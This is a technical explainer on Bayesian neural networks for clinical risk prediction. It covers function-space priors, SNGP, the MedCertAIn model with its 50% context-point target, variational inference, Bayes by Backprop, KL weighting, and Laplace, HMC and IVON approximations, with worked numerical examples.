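$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid f_w(x_i)) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\big(f_w(C)-m\big)^{\!\top} K^{-1}\big(f_w(C)-m\big).$$

The sum is the ordinary training loss. $C$ is a set of context points, which are inputs without outcomes, and $K$ is the Gaussian process covariance between them. The added term penalises logits that the prior considers unlikely. With a spread of 1, a single context point whose logit is 4.6 above the centre adds $4.6^2/2 = 10.6$ to the loss. For two similar points with a correlation of 0.61, moving both logits up by 1 from the centre adds 0.6, whereas moving one up and the other down by 1 adds 2.5. The penalty discourages a network from giving similar patients very different risks.

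After training, Cinquin and colleagues apply a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights. The distribution's width depends on how steeply the objective rises around those weights. They also cap each prediction's variance at its prior variance, because data can only reduce the variance in a linear model with normal noise. The Laplace approximation avoids a problem with an earlier method by Sun and colleagues, which used variational inference and the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. That divergence is infinite between a network and most Gaussian processes of interest.

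The method did well where scientists know a good covariance in advance. On 50 years of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, its mean squared error was 8.9, compared with 28.3 for the standard Laplace approximation and 35.7 for the Gaussian process itself, though the Gaussian process assigned a higher likelihood to the data. For clinical use, the effect of the choice of context points may be the more important finding. Cinquin and colleagues tested whether the network's uncertainty could distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, it did so with 99.4% accuracy when the context points were images of Japanese characters, but only 79.7% when they were random noise, about the same as the standard method's 80.1%. The penalty acts only where there are context points, so a modeller must guess what unfamiliar cases will look like. The software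 package *laplax* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) now includes the method.

### Return to the prior

A patient who resembles nobody in the training data should get the prior's risk back, with the prior's full uncertainty. Under a Gaussian process with a covariance that fades with distance, this follows in a few lines. Let $f_*$ be the new patient's logit and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ those of the training patients. Bayes' rule gives

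$$p(f_*, f_1,\dots,f_n \mid D) \;\propto\; p(f_*, f_1,\dots,f_n)\,\prod_i p(y_i \mid f_i).$$

If the new patient is far from everyone, the covariance between $f_*$ and each $f_i$ is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the prior splits into $p(f_*)\,p(f_1,\dots,f_n)$. No outcome $y_i$ involves $f_*$, and averaging over the training patients' logits leaves

$$p(f_* \mid D) = p(f_*) = \mathcal{N}(m, s^2).$$

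At intermediate distances from the data, the prediction moves gradually towards the prior mean. Suppose the only data are from one large group of identical patients with a known risk of 2%, a logit of −3.9. If the prior on each logit has mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, a patient whose logit has prior correlation $\rho$ with the group's has a posterior mean logit of $m + \rho(-3.9 - m)$ and a posterior standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The table compares a prior centred on the base rate with one centred on a logit of zero.

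| Distance from the group, in length scales | Correlation $\rho$ | Standard deviation of the logit | Central risk if the prior is centred on 7% | Central risk if the prior is centred on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 5.9% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 6.8% | 49% |

The logit's standard deviation is the same under both priors, so the uncertainty grows correctly in either case. The predicted risks are very different, however, because under the zero-centred prior a patient's predicted risk moves to about 50% merely because the patient is unusual.

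Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) derive this more fully in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*. They extend the derivation to patients with many close neighbours whose outcomes are pure noise, and conclude that these predictions also return to the prior. This conclusion assumes the outcomes are independent of the logit, which does not hold in an ordinary risk model, where the logit is the log odds of the outcome. If 50 of 100 near-identical patients die, the data put the logit close to 0 with little model uncertainty, wherever the prior is centred.

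Not every network prior returns predictions to the prior mean far from the data. In a ReLU network with normal weights, the covariance does not fade with distance, and the prior spread of the logit grows for unusual patients, from 3.4 to 9.6 in the earlier example.

### How SNGP builds distance into a network

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes two parts of an ordinary deep network, aiming to make its predictions return to the prior while needing only one pass per patient. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) presented the method, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) described it more fully.

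The output layer normally takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, $h(x)$. The result can be extreme for a patient far from all the training data, so long as the patient is also far from the boundary between high and low risk. SNGP replaces this layer with a Gaussian process that has an RBF covariance on $h(x)$. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow for large datasets, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with $D$ random features,

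$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{2s^2/D}\;\cos\!\big(-W h(x) + b\big), \qquad f(x) = \Phi(x)^{\top}\beta.$$

The random numbers $W$ and $b$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only the hidden layers and $\beta$. After training, with a standard normal prior on $\beta$, the variance of a patient's logit is

$$\Phi(x)^{\top}\Big(I + \sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,\Phi(x_i)\Phi(x_i)^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\Phi(x),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the estimated risk of training patient $i$. If no training patient has features like the new patient's, the sum contributes nothing in that direction and the variance is about $s^2$, the prior value. The factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ makes the variance depend on more than distance. A training patient with an estimated risk of 50% contributes 0.25 and one with a risk of 2% contributes 0.02, so in a low-risk region it takes about 13 times as many patients to reduce the uncertainty by the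 same amount.

Measuring distance in the hidden layer avoids the trouble with 20 raw variables, but training may map very different patients to the same hidden values. This fault is called feature collapse, and when it occurs the output layer cannot be used to distinguish an unfamiliar patient from a familiar one. SNGP's other change, spectral normalisation, addresses this. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which compute $x + g(x)$. If no $g$ can stretch a distance by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$, then after $B$ blocks the distance between two patients is between $(1-\alpha)^B$ and $(1+\alpha)^B$ times the original. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit by estimating how much each weight matrix can stretch its input and shrinking the matrix if the estimate is too high.

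The guarantee is loose, since with $\alpha = 0.5$ and five blocks, the hidden distance may be anything from 0.03 to 7.6 times the original. Liu and colleagues add that strict preservation is impossible when the hidden layer has fewer dimensions than the input, and probably undesirable, because too tight a limit leaves the network unable to learn much. In a medical record, the original distance also depends on how the variables were coded, so a yes/no column for chemotherapy may count for no more than a modest change in sodium.

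SNGP's Gaussian process has a mean of zero, so its predicted risk for an unfamiliar patient tends towards 50%. Liu and colleagues justify this as the cautious choice because, when nothing is known about a case, giving all outcomes equal probability minimises the worst possible loss. In a footnote, they call the strategy conservative and note that unfamiliar cases in practice are not always that adverse.

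Under log loss, a prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69 whether or not the event occurs. A prediction of 7% has a loss of 2.66 if the event occurs and 0.07 if it does not. If unfamiliar patients also have a 7% event rate, the average loss is 0.69 for the 50% prediction and 0.25 for the 7% prediction. The 50% prediction does better only if more than 24% of unfamiliar patients have the event. That is conceivable, since patients unlike the training data may be sicker, but it is still an assumption about them. Adding a constant of −2.6 to the logit would move the default prediction from 50% to the base rate without changing the method's other properties.

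Clinical researchers have often kept the prior mean at zero. In *Deep Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Uncertainty Estimation in Electronic Health Records*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2020) combined a network with a distribution over some of its weights and a Gaussian process output layer, so that predictions would also reflect uncertainty about the hidden features. They trained it on British primary-care records to predict first diagnoses of heart failure, diabetes and depression within six months. The Gaussian process prior had a mean of zero, although only 8.3%, 11.3% and 16% of the patients in the three datasets had the diagnosis.

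### MedCertAIn and its context points

*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) applies the idea of context points to patient records. Its model, MedCertAIn, predicts death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a database of more than 60,000 intensive-care stays, and the chest X-rays come from its companion, MIMIC-CXR. Only 6,215 stays qualified, because each had to include both kinds of data and last at least 48 hours. These were split into 4,485 for training, 488 for validation and 1,242 for testing.

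The underlying network, MedFuse, reads the time series of measurements with one component and the X-ray with another, then combines the two to compute a logit. MedCertAIn leaves this structure unchanged and alters the training. It needs examples on which the network ought to be uncertain, and it makes them without any labelling by doctors:

- The researchers corrupt all 4,485 training examples. They cut off the start of the time series, add random noise or reverse the order of time, and they crop, flip, blur, invert or recolour the X-ray.
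- They also look for patients whose X-ray and record do not seem to belong together. A separately trained network converts each into a list of numbers that should be similar for the same patient. The 862 patients with unusually low similarity join the context set, uncorrupted.

Training then maximises an objective with three terms,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p\big) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\tau\, f_w(C)^{\top} K^{-1} f_w(C)\big],$$

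where $q$ is the approximate posterior, a normal distribution with independent weights. The expected log-likelihood rewards weights that fit the outcomes. The KL term keeps $q$ near a base prior, which is centred on pretrained values for the hidden layers and on zero for the output layer. The last term is the penalty from FSP-Laplace with $m = 0$, up to a constant factor. Its covariance $K$ comes from the pretrained network's last hidden layer, so patients whom that network represents similarly have correlated logits. The base prior multiplied by the exponential of minus the penalty is the "data-driven prior" of the title. It is a prior in the formula, but altered training patients helped to build it.

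An earlier version, M2D2, used only corrupted examples. Lechuga Lopez, Rudner and Shamout (2023), in *Informative Priors Improve the Reliability of Multimodal Clinical Data Classification*, tested M2D2 on 25 acute conditions, with 7,756 training examples. AUROC was 0.735 with M2D2 and 0.729 with a standard prior, but selective AUROC was 0.748 with both. Selective AUROC is the average of the AUROCs computed after rejecting the most uncertain 0%, 1%, and so on up to 99% of test patients.

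The gains with MedCertAIn are much larger. The table below shows the main results for death in hospital. A deep ensemble averages several networks trained from different random starts, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is like AUROC but gives more weight to finding the few patients who die without raising too many false alarms.

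| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Selective AUPRC | Expected calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse, one set of weights | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.203 | 3.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 | 0.208 | 3.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.822 | 0.681 | 0.233 | 3.6 |
| Bayesian network, standard prior | 0.820 | 0.711 | 0.357 | 4.6 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.835 | 0.857 | 0.599 | 4.3 |

Most of the gain came from the crude corruptions, which alone gave a selective AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.749 for the mismatched patients alone. The X-ray alone was of little use, with MedCertAIn scoring 0.567 and MedFuse 0.569. Selective AUROC improved for both sexes and in every age group. Among the age groups, it improved most in patients over 60, from 0.631 to 0.863. All the data came from a single pair of linked databases, and the researchers call for tests at other institutions.

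### The 50% target

The penalty formula allows any target for each context point, but the paper's appendix sets every target to zero. The network's output is the logit, so a target of zero means a risk of 50%, although most patients in the study survived. A blurred X-ray or a truncated record is a reason to be less certain about a patient's risk, but hardly a reason to think the patient has an even chance of dying.

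The penalty also discourages model uncertainty at context points. For one context point whose logit has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ under $q$, the expected penalty is proportional to $\mu^2 + s^2$. It is smallest when both are zero, which means that every draw of the weights gives a risk of exactly 50%, with maximal data uncertainty and no model uncertainty. With $\tau$ and $K$ set to 1, and a base prior whose logit has a standard deviation of 3.4, the combined prior's logit has a standard deviation of about 0.7 at that point. The middle 95% of its risks runs from about 20% to 80%, compared with 0.1% to 99.9% for the base prior. The combined prior therefore concentrates fairly strongly on moderate to high risks at context points.

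The 862 mismatched patients are real training patients, so the likelihood pulls each one's logit towards the actual outcome while the penalty pulls it towards zero.

If the penalty raises estimated risks too far, calibration should worsen, especially where events are rare. The appendix gives calibration results for four outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

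| Outcome | Selective AUROC, MedFuse | Selective AUROC, MedCertAIn | Calibration error, MedFuse | Calibration error, MedCertAIn | Brier score, MedFuse | Brier score, MedCertAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (48 hours of data) | 0.659 | 0.857 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Death, 3 months | 0.582 | 0.683 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.068 | 0.076 |
| Death, 6 months | 0.544 | 0.683 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
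| Death, 1 year | 0.545 | 0.661 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.118 | 0.119 |

MedCertAIn's calibration error is higher than MedFuse's in all four rows. The Brier score worsens most at three months, where the event seems to be rarest. A Brier score of 0.068 from a model with little skill implies an event rate of roughly 7%. This pattern fits an upward pull on risks, though other differences in training could also produce it. Lechuga López and colleagues acknowledge that better selective prediction does not consistently bring better calibration.

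### Entropy of the averaged prediction

MedCertAIn ranks patients by the Shannon entropy of the averaged prediction. For a yes/no outcome with posterior mean risk $\bar p$, this is

$$-\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p).$$

This entropy depends only on the mean risk $\bar p$. It is highest at 50% and falls steadily on either side, so ranking patients by entropy is the same as ranking them by how close their mean risk is to 50%. A patient whose risk is certainly 15% and another whose risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29% both have a mean risk of 15% and an entropy of 0.42 nats, so MedCertAIn would treat them as equally uncertain. Averaging the entropy over each patient's possible risks would distinguish them, giving 0.42 nats for the first patient and 0.33 for the second. The difference of 0.09 is due to model uncertainty about the second patient's risk.

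Every selective score in the tables therefore depends only on mean risks and outcomes, so the spread of a patient's risk distribution cannot have contributed directly. A network with a single set of weights, and so no model uncertainty, can also score well. The appendix tests DrFuse, another ordinary network for records and X-rays, on predicting death in hospital. Its selective AUROC was 0.785, compared with 0.711 for the Bayesian network with a standard prior, but its calibration error was 8.9 points, the worst of any model tested on that outcome.

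The two design choices depend on each other. The penalty moves the mean risk of odd-looking inputs towards 50%, and entropy is highest for patients near 50%. This can work as a flag for doubtful inputs, which probably explains much of the improvement. If the target were a 7% base rate, the entropy of an unfamiliar patient would be only 0.25 out of a possible 0.69, and the method would keep the patients it was supposed to reject. But a clinician who sees only a predicted risk of 50% cannot tell whether it comes from a very sick patient or a bad X-ray.

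The comparisons do not show how much of the gain requires a Bayesian method. One baseline was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant and so cannot change which patients are closest to 50%. Its selective AUROC was 0.657, almost the same as MedFuse's. A fairer simple baseline would subtract the base rate's logit from MedFuse's output logit before ranking patients by uncertainty. Selective AUROC is also noisy at high rejection rates, since at 99% rejection only about 12 of the 1,242 test patients are left.

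Lechuga López and colleagues describe entropy as a simple and widely used proxy for uncertainty and note that it depends on the network, the approximate posterior and the prior. Blattmann and colleagues reject entropy for risk models because it is highest at a predicted risk of 50%. They measure the strength of evidence as the distance between a patient's mean logit and the logit of the base rate, and model uncertainty as the variance of the logit. Their evidence measure makes sense only if the prior is also centred on the base rate. With a zero-centred prior and a 7% event rate, a patient unlike anyone in the data would appear to have 13-to-1 evidence in favour of the event.

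### Priors from medical knowledge, other hospitals and simulated data

Corrupted records can be used to indicate where a network should be unsure, but a prior can also encode what doctors know about risk itself. In *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) use variational inference to turn any knowledge that a loss function can express into a prior on weights, which gives more probability to networks that respect that knowledge. For a mortality model, the loss might measure how often the predicted risk falls when blood lactate rises and everything else stays the same. They report better predictions than with isotropic Gaussian or Gaussian process priors on tasks that drew on physics, fairness and healthcare knowledge, and they transferred learned priors between network designs. The rule has to be right, however. For example, a rule that higher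 values mean higher risk would be wrong for potassium, because both low and high levels are dangerous.

Other datasets can supply a prior when nobody can write the rule down. In meta-learning, the modeller has data $D_1,\dots,D_T$ from many related problems, such as the same outcome at $T$ hospitals, and chooses the prior's parameters $\lambda$ to make all of them probable:

$$\max_\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \int p(D_t \mid w)\,p_\lambda(w)\,dw.$$

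For the intercept alone, if the logits of the event rate at 20 hospitals have a mean of −2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, then before a new hospital contributes any records, its event rate is likely to be between about 3% and 14%. The learned prior is good only to the extent that the new hospital resembles the old ones. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) combines learned priors with amortised inference, in which a trained network produces the approximate posterior for a new dataset without further fitting.

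Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues introduced TabPFN in 2022. Instead of using real datasets, they generated a vast number of artificial tables from random causal models and trained one network to predict the missing outcomes in each table from the rows that have them. A hospital would give the trained network its past records together with a new patient's, and get back a probability in a single pass. The prior is the program that generates the tables, so a clinician can question it only by asking what it generates, such as how often events are rare or how many variables matter. For a yes/no outcome, the network approximates the posterior mean risk under that prior. It returns only this average, not the spread of risks around it, so it cannot distinguish patients such as A and B by their model uncertainty.

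## How variational inference approximates the posterior

Once a modeller has chosen a prior, Bayes' rule defines the posterior exactly. Computing it requires the denominator of the rule,

$$p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw,$$

which is the probability of the data averaged over every setting of the weights. In the toy hospital with two possible settings, this was a sum of two terms, 0.5 × 0.0189 + 0.5 × 0.0029 = 0.0109. A logistic regression with 20 predictors has 21 coefficients, so trying ten values of each would take $10^{21}$ evaluations. For a network with a million weights the figure is $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Linear models with normal noise have a formula that avoids the sum, but hidden layers and a sigmoid rule it out. Averaging over random draws from the prior also fails, because the few networks that fit the data dominate the average, and a sample of any practical size would miss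 them.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference avoids the integral by searching a family of simple distributions for the member $q(w)$ closest to the posterior. In the mean-field approximation, each weight has its own normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of all the others. Closeness here means a small KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(w) - \ln p(w \mid D)\big].$$

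This still contains the unknown posterior. But Bayes' rule gives $\ln p(w \mid D) = \ln p(w) + \ln p(D \mid w) - \ln p(D)$, and substituting it and rearranging leads to

$$\ln p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(w \mid D)\big).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so raising the first part lowers the last, the distance from $q$ to the posterior. That distance is never negative, so the first part can never exceed $\ln p(D)$, the log of the "evidence". The first part is therefore called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term, the expected log-likelihood, is high when networks drawn from $q$ fit the outcomes. Its second term penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior.

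In the toy hospital, $\ln p(D)$ is −4.52. A $q$ that keeps the prior's 50% on each setting has zero KL divergence from the prior and an ELBO of −4.91. A $q$ that puts all its probability on the 5% setting fits the data better, but its KL divergence from the prior is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, so its ELBO is −4.66. The true posterior, with 87% on the 5% setting and 13% on the other, has an ELBO equal to $\ln p(D)$. A neural network's posterior is almost never in the mean-field family, so a gap between the ELBO and $\ln p(D)$ almost always remains.

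### One training step of Bayes by Backprop

The expected log-likelihood is an average over all the networks that $q$ could produce, and it can't be computed exactly in practice. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) estimates it from random draws with an algorithm called Bayes by Backprop. The algorithm stores two numbers per weight, $\mu$ and $\rho$, and sets $\sigma = \ln(1+e^{\rho})$ to keep $\sigma$ positive.

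Training requires the gradient, which is how much the loss changes when $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changes slightly. Bayes by Backprop draws $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and computes $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, because a number drawn directly from $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)$ has no formula connecting it to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The derivative of $w$ is 1 with respect to $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ with respect to $\sigma$.

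As an example, take a model with one uncertain weight and logit $f = -2.4 + wx$, where $x$ is a patient's standardised blood lactate. The weight has prior N(0,1) and currently has $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The 10,000 training patients come in 100 minibatches of 100. One step goes as follows:

1. The computer draws $\varepsilon$, say 1.2, which makes $w = 0.62$.
2. It runs the minibatch through the model. A patient with $x = 2$ gets a logit of −1.16 and a risk of 23.9%. This patient died, so the loss is $-\ln 0.239 = 1.43$.
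3. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of that loss with respect to $w$, which is $(0.239 - 1) \times 2 = -1.52$. The gradients of the other 99 patients are added to it.
4. The patient's gradient for $\mu$ is the same −1.52. For $\sigma$ it is $-1.52 \times 1.2 = -1.83$. (A further factor, $1/(1+e^{-\rho})$, converts it into a gradient for $\rho$.)
5. The KL term has gradient $\mu = 0.5$ for the mean and $\sigma - 1/\sigma = -9.9$ for the standard deviation. Dividing by the 100 minibatches leaves 0.005 and −0.099, so that one pass through the data counts the prior once.
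6. The optimiser moves both numbers a small step against the total gradient.

Training an ordinary network also requires the gradient in step 3, so the extra computation is small. The KL term can be divided unequally among minibatches. Blundell and colleagues had good results when they assigned about half of it to the first minibatch of each pass, a quarter to the second, and so on, so that the data almost entirely determine the later updates. They estimate the KL term from the same random draw instead of a formula, which allows priors for which no such formula exists. Their prior was a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution, for which Valdenegro-Toro gives default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5.

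A single draw can push $\sigma$ in either direction. On average, the likelihood pushes it down, because random variation in a weight worsens the fit, and the KL term pushes it up towards the prior's value. With a prior standard deviation of $s$, the two balance when

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \sum_i x_i^2\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the risk of patient $i$. If risks are near 7% and $x^2$ averages 1, then 10,000 patients give $\sigma = 0.039$ and 500 patients give $\sigma = 0.17$. If nobody in the data has a nonzero $x$, $\sigma$ stays at the prior's value, as with the drug that the training hospital never prescribed.

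### From repeated draws to a risk distribution

After training, the same sampling method produces a patient's risk distribution. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, five draws of $\varepsilon$ (−1.1, 0.3, 1.6, −0.4 and 0.8) give a patient with $x = 2$ risks of 16.5%, 20.7%, 25.4%, 18.5% and 22.4%. Their average, 20.7%, estimates the posterior mean risk. Over many draws, the middle 95% of risks runs from 14% to 27%. For a patient with $x = 6$, far outside the usual range, the middle 95% runs from 36% to 86%, because the error in $w$ is multiplied by six.

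Dusenberry and colleagues used 200 draws per patient. For patient B, whose logit had a standard deviation of 1.2, the random error of the average is about 0.9 percentage points with 200 draws and about 4 percentage points with ten. The ends of a 95% interval are less stable than the average because only five of the 200 draws lie beyond each end. The number of draws can be chosen at prediction time, whereas a deep ensemble requires training and storing every network in advance.

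### What a precise weight costs

When $q$ and the prior are both normal, the KL term is a sum with one entry per weight. For a prior $\mathcal{N}(0,s^2)$, each entry is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2s^2} - \frac12.$$

If a weight has the prior N(0,1) and an approximate posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the KL divergence from the prior is $2.30 + 0.13 - 0.5 = 1.93$ nats. The shift in mean contributes only 0.125 nats, and the smaller standard deviation contributes the rest.

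A precise weight is worthwhile only if it raises the expected log-likelihood by at least as much as it raises the KL divergence from the prior. With 10,000 patients and a 7% event rate, a model that gives everyone a risk of 7% has a total log loss of about 2,540 nats. A model that predicted every outcome with certainty would have a loss of zero, so no model can improve on the 7% model by more than about 2,540 nats. The last column below shows how many precise weights would add that much to the KL divergence.

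| Mean of the weight | Standard deviation | Cost in nats | Weights that 2,540 nats can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | about 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | about 5,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.93 | about 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.23 | about 600 |

A real model gains far less than the maximum. If it lowered the average loss per patient from 0.254 to 0.20, it would gain about 540 nats of log-likelihood, enough to offset the KL penalty for 280 weights with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1.

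In the intensive-care database that Dusenberry and colleagues used, 9,974 patients died. The outcomes of all its patients contain at most about 24,000 nats of information, or 0.004 for each of the network's 6.16 million weights. That is enough to move each weight's mean by only 0.09 prior standard deviations, without making any weight more precise. The prior term can therefore outweigh the data in a large network, in which case the ELBO is highest when most weights stay close to the prior and the network learns little. Lechuga López and colleagues cite earlier findings that mean-field networks with standard normal priors do worse than ordinary networks.

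This problem comes more from the approximation than from Bayes' rule. An exact posterior can tightly constrain a few combinations of weights and leave the rest at the prior, but a mean-field $q$ cannot represent combinations and incurs a separate KL penalty for each weight.

### Reducing the weight of the KL term

Practitioners commonly respond by multiplying the KL term by a number below 1. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) shows that multiplying it by $T$ has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$. A KL weight of 0.1 therefore treats every patient as ten identical patients, and the budget in the example rises from 2,540 to 25,400 nats. (A related adjustment sharpens the whole posterior, prior included.)

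A KL weight below 1 produces false precision. In the lactate example with 10,000 patients, a KL weight of 0.1 reduces $\sigma$ from 0.039 to 0.012 without any new data. Network weights that the data don't inform keep their prior width, so the narrowing mainly affects predictions for patients similar to those in the training set.

Modellers can also phase in the KL term gradually, so that the network fits the data before the full penalty applies. Dusenberry and colleagues set the length of this phase by automatic search. For four of their five Bayesian networks, the search selected between 880,000 and 998,000 steps, close to the maximum of one million. If training stops before the phase ends, the KL term never reaches full strength. For the network in which every weight was uncertain, the search also selected a recurrent layer of 16 units, compared with 1,024 for the ordinary network. A plausible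 reason is that each uncertain weight adds to the KL penalty.

*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) drops the KL term altogether. It relies instead on gradient descent's tendency to favour some solutions over others, which the paper characterises mathematically for linear models with more weights than data points. Its results were competitive with those of other Bayesian methods, and it needed little more computation than ordinary training.

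### Choosing the prior's scale with the same objective

A narrower prior also reduces the KL penalty on precise weights. For a weight with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, the penalty is 2.50 nats under N(0,1) but 0.88 under a zero-mean prior with a standard deviation of 0.15. Because the ELBO is a lower bound on the log probability of the data under a given prior, the prior's scale could be adjusted to maximise it. This would need no separate validation patients, an advantage for a hospital with few events, but Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they tried it. They suggested that the prior, which has few parameters, adapts too quickly to the poor weights at the start of training and then keeps the network near them.

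Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, give a further explanation. They study networks with many more weights ($D$) than training examples ($N$), and a $q$ in which all weights share a single standard deviation. In a regression model where they can calculate everything exactly, the best variance for $q$, as a fraction of the prior's, is

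$$\frac{D}{D + \kappa N r},$$

where $r$ is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance and $\kappa$ is a multiplier on the log-likelihood, equal to 1 in the standard ELBO. With a million weights, 100 examples and $r = 4$, the fraction is 0.9996, so $q$ is almost as wide as the prior. Harvey and colleagues recommend $\kappa = D/N$, which brings it down to 0.2.

The same failure occurred in a large image network with over a million weights, trained on 1,000 photographs in ten classes. The $q$ that maximised the standard ELBO classified 28.6% of test photographs correctly, compared with 87.3% for the $q$ that maximised the reweighted version.

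With the reweighted objective, learning the prior's scale becomes practical. For a prior centred on pretrained weights, the best prior variance at any point in training is

$$\lambda = \sigma_q^2 + \text{average of } (\mu_j - \mu_j^{\text{pretrained}})^2.$$

If the weights have typically moved 0.05 from their pretrained values and $\sigma_q$ is 0.02, the prior's standard deviation becomes 0.054. One search over 36 prior settings and four learning rates took 88.5 hours, while the new method took 2.2 hours and reached comparable accuracy.

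For clinical risk, the drawback is $\kappa$. With a million weights and 10,000 patients, $\kappa$ is 100, so each patient counts as a hundred. In the lactate example, this reduces $\sigma$ from 0.039 to 0.004. Harvey and colleagues report that their method underestimates uncertainty far from the data. They also found that using only the means of the weights was about as accurate as averaging ten draws, as one would expect if $q$ had become very narrow. Their method looks better suited to choosing a prior scale than to producing a patient's interval. They tested it on images and text, not patient records.

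### Dropout, Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, does not need a separate variance parameter for each weight. Dropout normally switches off random units only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, so each pass gives a slightly different risk estimate. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this has a variational interpretation, although training does not optimise the ELBO directly. The dropout rate largely determines the spread of the estimates. If 100 units each add 0.2 to a patient's logit or subtract 0.2 from it, a 10% dropout rate gives the logit a standard deviation of 0.67, whether the network learned those contributions from 500 patients or 500,000. More data reduce this spread only if the modeller retunes the rate or the contributions change.

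The Laplace approximation, which FSP-Laplace uses, centres a normal distribution on the fitted weights. For a single weight, it has the same balance equation as variational inference, except that it uses the curvature of the loss at the fitted value instead of the average curvature over $q$. The full curvature matrix for 6.16 million weights would have 38 trillion entries, so most implementations keep only its diagonal or apply the method only to the last layer. Many also replace the network with a linear approximation around the fitted weights, which makes the logit exactly normal and centred on the ordinary network's output. The method can add uncertainty estimates to an existing risk model without retraining it, but it describes only the neighbourhood of one solution.

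Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior without restricting it to a simple family. It treats the negative log of the posterior as a landscape and the current weights as a ball rolling over it. The computer gives the ball a random push, follows its path for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position using a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated path. The rule compares two positions, so the unknown $p(D)$ cancels. After the modeller discards an initial period, the remaining positions are samples from the posterior. Arbel and colleagues describe such methods as exact in the limit of many samples, but note that they may require a prohibitive amount of computation in high dimensions. Every small step requires a gradient over the whole training set, so researchers use the method mainly as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

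### IVON

Bayes by Backprop scales poorly partly because its gradients are noisy. Improved Variational Online Newton, or IVON, uses the same ELBO and the same mean-field family but a different optimiser. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, compute each standard deviation from a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the average loss,

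$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay, which takes the place of the prior, and $\lambda$ is an effective sample size. Setting $\lambda$ to the number of training examples gives the standard ELBO, and a larger value is equivalent to a smaller KL weight. Shen and colleagues warn that training becomes unstable if $\lambda$ is too small, and that the posterior collapses and gives little benefit if $\lambda$ is too large.

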